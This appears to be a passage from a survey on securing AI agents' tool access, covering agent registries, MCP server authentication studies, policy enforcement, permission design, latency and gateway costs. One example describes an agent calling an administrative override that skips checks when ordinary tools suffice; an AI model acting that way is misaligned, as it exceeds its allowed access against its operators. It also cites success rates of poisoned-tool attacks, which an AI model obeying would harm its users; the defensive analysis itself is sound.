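*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directory of agents for the whole internet. A registration authority would check each agent, and a certificate authority trusted by every agent would issue the agent's certificate. A body similar to ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, might manage the names. The paper recognizes the danger of false data in the registry, but one of its defenses, strict checks by the registration authority, works only if that authority is honest.

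The revised version, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), reduces that dependence. It ties each agent to a web domain and records every registration, new version and revocation in an append-only log. Different organizations can run the registration authorities, the logs and the search services. A separate monitor compares agents' live records with the log and publishes any differences. It can't revoke anything, so a compromised monitor could raise false alarms but couldn't shut agents down.

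This version still requires trust in the registration authority and the log, which Courtney and colleagues call "chokepoints". The log does make it unnecessary to trust any single database, as GoDaddy, the domain company that helped design this version, says. But Courtney and colleagues write that if someone steals the key that signs the log, every record in it becomes untrustworthy. Outsiders who kept earlier roots could still show that old entries had changed, but they couldn't tell whether a new entry was genuine. In GoDaddy's own service, each agent has two certificates. The company's public certificate authority issues one, unless the publisher supplies its own, and GoDaddy names a private ANS authority as the issuer of the other.

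Basic registration requires only control of a domain, so look-alike names remain a problem, as they do in the official MCP Registry. In the designers' example, a payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier's agent and might pay an imitation instead. A registered legal-entity number would help distinguish the real supplier, but it is optional, and the payment agent would have to check it.

### Blockchains and the return of central trust

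Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Sigstore is a partly centralized root of trust. They suggest also recording signatures on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, through the proposed standard ERC-8004, whose registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026.

*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) argues that putting agents' identities on a blockchain "relocates the trust problem rather than resolving it". A blockchain entry proves that someone created an identity, but not that a separate operator is behind it or that the agent does anything. ERC-8004 leaves that to a second registry, which collects feedback. By September 1, 2026, the feedback registry held 505,567 pieces of feedback from only 21,872 addresses, equal to 7% of the number of addresses that had registered agents.

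Feedback is also cheap to fake. According to *AgentValve* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90 on every blockchain they measured. The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain. These weaknesses in reputation scores don't undermine the narrower idea of using a blockchain to show that nobody has changed an old signature.

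Pautsch and colleagues, who designed the AgentHub registry, expect central management to remain valuable because nearly all major software registries are centralized. They would still require signed entries and public logs so that outsiders can check what the central party does. The Agent Name Service is likely to need some central decisions too. Its designers want many registration authorities, but a client would download the certificates of all the "compliant" ones from a federation registry, so whoever maintains that registry decides which authorities the client trusts.

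## What these systems cost to build and run

A registry provides protection only when other software acts on its entries. A company that adds a gateway to the design by Narajala and colleagues has to make seven parts work together.

| Part | What happens if it doesn't fit the rest |
|---|---|
| Registry | Policies refer to tools that no longer exist |
| Identity system | Several agents share one identity |
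| Secrets store | Agents keep their own copies of the tools' keys |
| Policy engine | A rule depends on an amount or address that the engine never receives |
| Gateway | Agents reach the tools by another route |
| Logs | Nobody can match the records of two systems |
| Each tool's own login | The tool ignores expiry times and scopes |

Narajala and colleagues count this complexity among the limitations of their design. Each part can also fail. If every call needs all seven parts, and each part works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others, calls succeed 99.3% of the time (0.999⁷). That is about 61 hours of failure a year, compared with 9 hours for a single part. To reduce failed calls, the company can run spare copies, which adds maintenance, or let calls through when a check is unavailable, which gives attackers a reason to cause failures.

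### A tool that accepts only a permanent key

Suppose an outside supplier runs the text summarizer and gives each customer one permanent API key. At 16:59, agent_id_123 passes every check in the registry design and receives the key from the secrets store.

| What the company's rules intend | What the key allows |
|---|---|
| Use only until 17:00 | Use at any hour |
| No more than 1,000 requests a day | As many calls as the supplier accepts |
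| Only the scopes "read" and "execute" | Everything the company's account can do |
| No access after an administrator removes the agent | Access until the supplier cancels the key |
| A record of what each agent did | A supplier's log that shows only the company's name |

When agents share one key to a summarizer, canceling it to block one agent also interrupts the others, so an administrator may hesitate. A gateway can mostly solve this by keeping the key and adding it to approved calls, so that agents never receive it. The company must then run software that handles every document sent to the summarizer. It must also replace the old key, because an agent with a copy could still call the summarizer directly.

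### One policy in four places

Parts that fit together can still apply a policy unevenly. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost can check a call inside the agent's code, in a hook that a coding agent runs before using a tool, in a web proxy, or in an MCP gateway. All four query the same policy engine.

The engine made the same decision in all four places whenever a request reached it. But the hook failed on five test requests with extremely large whole numbers and did not send them to the engine. Under Oathpost's default setting, the hook let such calls proceed and only added one to a counter of missing records for each.

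Of Shaw's 1,540 test cases, 1,195 could not be tested at the MCP gateway and 1,188 could not be tested at the hook. The test setup explains 878 and 857 of these, respectively. The software itself could not express the rest, more than 300 at each point. For example, a web request carries no record of who delegated the task. An administrator may therefore write a correct rule that never takes effect. Shaw advises operators to confirm, for each enforcement point, that every rule they rely on can be triggered there.

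Checking only whether calls are allowed or denied can also miss a fault. When Shaw deliberately dropped an argument from requests, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases because no current rule depended on the missing value. The fault would matter as soon as someone wrote a rule that did. These results come from one system whose developer also wrote the tests, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

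### 7,973 servers on the public internet

Many MCP servers have no login. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two databases of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were MCP servers.

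| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Permanent token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Permanent keys are nearly as common as OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses without logging in.

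The researchers then tested the login procedure of 119 servers that used OAuth. Every one had at least one flaw. They sorted the flaws into nine types and four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Client self-registration | The login server lets a stranger register a program with any return address, or accepts a program that never registered | 115 (96.6%) |
| Clients on users' own devices | The server doesn't insist on the secret that ties a login to the client that started it, or the approval page doesn't show where the login code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
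| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The server sends codes to unapproved addresses, accepts a code twice or fails to link a reply to its request | 34 (28.6%) |
| Login to a second service | The MCP server drops a protection when it logs in elsewhere for the user, or trusts return information that someone could have altered | 18 (15.1%) |

In the worst cases, a user who approved what looked like a normal login could give an attacker access to the account behind the server. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaws to the suppliers, and nine of the flaws received numbers in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

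### How 2,428 servers became 119

The figure of 96.6% depends heavily on which servers the researchers could test.

| Step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Servers that use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Keep those that advertise self-registration | 1,118 |
| Remove 387 duplicates and 32 that needed no login | 699 |
| Remove 573 that the researchers couldn't test | 126 |
| Remove 7 that replied without any action by the user | 119 |

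The researchers kept only servers with self-registration because registering by hand at each of the others would have taken too long. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was a self-registration service that accepted any return address. The 1,310 servers that advertised no such service probably don't have this flaw. Of the 573 servers that couldn't be tested, 316 had strict company access controls, so the selection also removed many of the servers likely to be best protected.

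The study therefore shows that open self-registration is nearly always carelessly implemented on the servers researchers can reach, but not that 96.6% of all OAuth servers have the problem. It leaves out servers behind company firewalls, which are the ones an administrator-run registry would mostly list. A supplier's claim that its product "supports OAuth" is weak evidence of a safe login, so a company that relies on it needs someone to test it.

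### The audit of 414 servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) examined what servers do after a client connects. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 live servers in four rounds during July. A program with 34 test modules then tested 414 of them for weaknesses such as tools that pass a caller's text to a database or the operating system without checking it. Padilla left out tests that might have overloaded a server.

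The audit led to 68 vulnerability reports, each of which Padilla had checked by hand. One server let a caller alter its database query, and another could be made to contact the private address where a cloud machine keeps its credentials. Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no login.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, though some of those used permanent tokens or API keys instead. Padilla counted the servers that let anyone call a tool without a credential in only one round, and found 106 of 464 (23%). The 91.8% is also partly a result of the method, because Padilla tested only servers that answered an anonymous request, which excluded any server that required OAuth from the first message.

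| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 |
| Servers tested in depth | 119 | 414 |
| Condition for the deeper test | OAuth with self-registration | A useful answer to an anonymous request |
| What the test examined | The login procedure | Mainly the tools behind it |
| Servers without any login | 40.55% of 7,973 | 23% of 464 |
| Main gap | Servers with manual registration or strict access controls | Servers that refuse strangers |

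One sample consists entirely of servers that use OAuth, and the other consists mostly of servers that don't. Neither is random, so their percentages can't be combined into a rate for MCP as a whole. Padilla also worked alone and has not yet measured how often the test program raises false alarms, so the 68 confirmed reports are more reliable than the broader counts.

Padilla's repeated scans found that 193 (41.6%) of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21 were unreachable three days later. Some may have been developers' laptops that were temporarily offline. Still, a company that lists outside servers in its registry will have to keep checking that they exist, and each server that moves will need a new entry and perhaps a new review.

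### From 100,000 pairs to 900 decisions

Setting permissions takes more work as the number of agents and tools grows. A company with 200 agents and 500 tools has 200 × 500 = 100,000 agent-tool pairs. At one minute per pair, one person would need about 42 working weeks to decide which agents may use which tools. If each tool had separate read and write permissions, the number of decisions would double.

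If the company instead defines 10 roles and 20 groups of tools, and puts each agent in one role and each tool in one group, it makes 900 decisions. Of these, 200 set which roles may use which groups, 200 assign agents to roles and 500 assign tools to groups. A new tool needs one decision instead of 200. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy that works this way, with tags such as "payments" and "analytics" on the tools and a file that lists the tags each role may use.

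The company gives up precision in return. Each group contains 25 tools on average, so an agent that needs one tool from each of four groups gets access to 100 tools. The allowed_tools list in Narajala and colleagues' design could remove the 96 it doesn't need. But if 200 agents each have a list of 12 tools, somebody has to keep 2,400 entries up to date, which cancels much of the saving.

Extra permissions matter because agents use them. In an example from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a user asks an agent to change a setting on the test version of an inventory service. Ordinary tools can do this, but the agent first calls an administrative override that skips the usual checks. In another, the agent starts with an ordinary tool and switches to an administrative one after a temporary error. So even if a company groups its tools by subject, it should keep the administrative ones separate.

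A language model can do some of the sorting. Yan, whose study of standing permission rules appeared earlier, also built a classifier that labels tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools it had not seen, its main label matched the human reviewers' label for 90%, but its full set of labels matched theirs for only 69%. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so the classifier might do better on ordinary ones. Even so, a person should check the labels of any tool that can spend money or delete something.

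### Mistakes in the rules

There is little research on how often people write the wrong access rules for agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that all the access-control papers it reviewed assume the policy is correct and examine only whether the system enforces it. Evidence from cloud computing suggests that this assumption is too optimistic.

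Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analyzed 789 open-source applications made of small programs that run on Amazon's cloud. In 47.7% of the applications, developers had granted more permissions than the code appeared to need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

Grouping was again part of the reason for the excess permissions, as all the programs shared a single policy in 88.6% of the applications. One task manager gave its five programs the same six permissions, though each needed only one, so the program that only listed tasks could also delete them. On average, the researchers could remove 74% of the permissions from applications with a shared policy, and 41% even from those with a separate policy for each program.

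The estimates of the minimum permissions an application needs may be somewhat too strict. When the researchers cut five applications to that minimum and ran them on Amazon's cloud, 21 of 31 programs worked as before. A company that removes unused permissions automatically should expect to break something and needs a quick way to restore access.

Using a language model to write the rules saves typing but introduces other errors. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave a model 372 written access requirements to turn into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed every check. A longer process, which broke each requirement into parts and tested the code, raised this to 50.3%. The checks included coding style, so a failed result did not necessarily grant the wrong access.

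Some of the errors were dangerous, though. With the single prompt, the model handled only 37.5% of prohibitions correctly, compared with 87.5% for the longer process. It often wrote a policy that allowed nothing by default and left out the actual prohibition. Such a policy blocks the forbidden requests only until someone adds a broad permission, because it has no prohibition to override that permission. The model also tended to drop conditions, so a rule for "the assigned nurse" could admit every nurse. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that policies written by people are hard to verify too. Whoever writes a rule, the company should test it with requests that should fail as well as requests that should succeed.

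### Delay

Security checks slow an agent down much less than its model does. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports medians of 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.97 seconds for a call to an outside tool. Both times come from a client far from the model's servers, and agents in actual use waited less.

Four papers give figures to compare with this. *aiAuthZ* (2026) timed decisions on the same machine and also cites a figure for looking up permissions in a cloud registry. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) added a control layer to a tool that copies files, and *Cartograph* (2026) compared calls through its gateway with direct ones. Shaw timed complete decisions on a laptop, including the time to write a log entry.

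| Check | Time | Compared with a 5.2-second step |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the same machine (*aiAuthZ*) | Up to 0.03 ms | Less than 0.001% |
| Control layer for file copies (*From Tool Connection to Execution Control*) | About 0.3 ms | 0.006% |
| Gateway on the same machine (*Cartograph*) | About 5 ms | 0.1% |
| Check inside the agent's code (Shaw) | 39.5 ms | 0.8% |
| Cloud registry lookup (cited in *aiAuthZ*) | 53 ms | 1.0% |
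| Check in an MCP gateway (Shaw) | 91.8 ms | 1.8% |

Most of these tests ran on one machine, but a company's gateway usually runs on another. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured 0.39 milliseconds for an MCP call within one machine. It estimates about 62 milliseconds for a call through a remote proxy, and more than 300 for the slowest 1% of calls. These delays are still small compared with the time a model call takes. SAGA's check through a distant Provider takes 165 milliseconds per token, and only replicated agreement, at about 2.5 seconds, comes close to the time of a model call.

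How much a check slows a system depends on the kind of work. In the tasks that *JS²* (2026) measured, the model took between 60% and 99.9% of the total time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that searches, databases and other parts outside the model took most of the time in five of ten applications. A check's delay is a small share of the total time when either the model or the tools are slow, but a large share when a program makes many quick calls without returning to the model. The file copy in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* took 2.28 milliseconds, so a 92-millisecond check before each copy would make the job about 40 times as long.

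Some of the delay that people blame on a gateway comes from starting the tool and connecting to it. In Cartograph's test, starting the tool's program took about 400 milliseconds and opening the MCP session took another 250, with or without the gateway. Keeping the program running between calls would save far more time than removing the gateway's check.

Logs take up more space as the system grows. After 1,000 file-copying jobs, the control layer in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* held 10,003 log entries, or about ten per job. If a company's 200 agents each did 100 such jobs a day, they would produce 73 million entries a year, and the company would have to decide how long to keep them.

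### The cost of showing every tool

A gateway's effect on the model can matter more than the time it takes to check a call. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, tested seven MCP gateways with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Four of the gateways gave the model the complete list of tools. The other three let it search for tools as it needed them. These are the averages with GPT-5.4:

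| | Full list, no extra tools | Full list, 1,500 extra | Search, no extra tools | Search, 1,500 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 64.1 s | 30.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tokens per turn | 8,300 | 233,300 | 9,100 | 12,600 |
| Tasks completed | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |

AI companies charge for a model's work by the token, which is a piece of text. In the full-list gateways, each extra tool added about 150 tokens to every turn. At that rate, showing an agent all 500 of a company's tools would add about 75,000 tokens per turn, while showing it only the 12 it is permitted to use would add about 1,800. Narajala and colleagues' registry filters tools by permission, so the savings may offset part of its cost.

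Searching also gave poisoned tools fewer chances to reach the model. Without extra tools, attacks through tools or their surroundings succeeded 30.9% of the time with the search gateways and 47.2% with the full-list ones. But the older GPT-5.1 completed only 47.5% of its tasks on average when it had to search, compared with 75.3% when it was given the full list. The researchers ran each main test only once, so small differences between gateways may be chance.

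### Changing standards

A company also has to rebuild parts of the system when the standards change. A company that built its MCP login in March 2025 has since faced three revisions, and the next is due in March 2027. Each revision can require changes to clients, MCP servers and login servers, which often belong to different organizations. Zhou and colleagues believe this pace helps explain the flaws they found. Many developers seem to have built just enough for a login to work and left out the protections.

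The latest revision deprecated client self-registration, which 46% of the OAuth servers in Zhou and colleagues' study advertised. The operators of those servers will eventually have to move their clients to another method, and may need to support both during the change.

### Buying the system from a supplier

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell registries, identities and gateways that already work together, and they do much of the work of following new standards. For a company without a security engineering team, buying from them is probably safer than assembling seven parts itself. The company still has to decide which agent needs which tool, because the supplier doesn't know the company's business.

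The supplier's mistakes also affect the customer. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 Amazon accidentally changed a ready-made policy for its own support service. The policy was meant to allow access only to information about stored files, but the change added permission to read their contents. Customers had not written the policy and couldn't have prevented the error. They could have noticed it only if they were watching for changes.

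Switching suppliers later can be difficult because identities, policies and logs may all be in the old supplier's format, and a different gateway can change how well the agents work. In Zheng and colleagues' test, agents using GPT-5.1 completed between 23.3% and 78.0% of tasks, depending on the gateway. With GPT-5.4 the range was only 82.0% to 89.3%, so better models make switching less risky for ordinary work. Policies need separate testing, because Shaw's results show that they can lose some of their effect when moved to another enforcement point.

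While a company is still satisfied with its supplier, it can prepare for this by keeping its own copies of the registry entries, policies and logs, along with test requests and their expected answers. Running those requests after every update would also reveal a change like Amazon's, provided that one of them tries to read a file the policy should protect.
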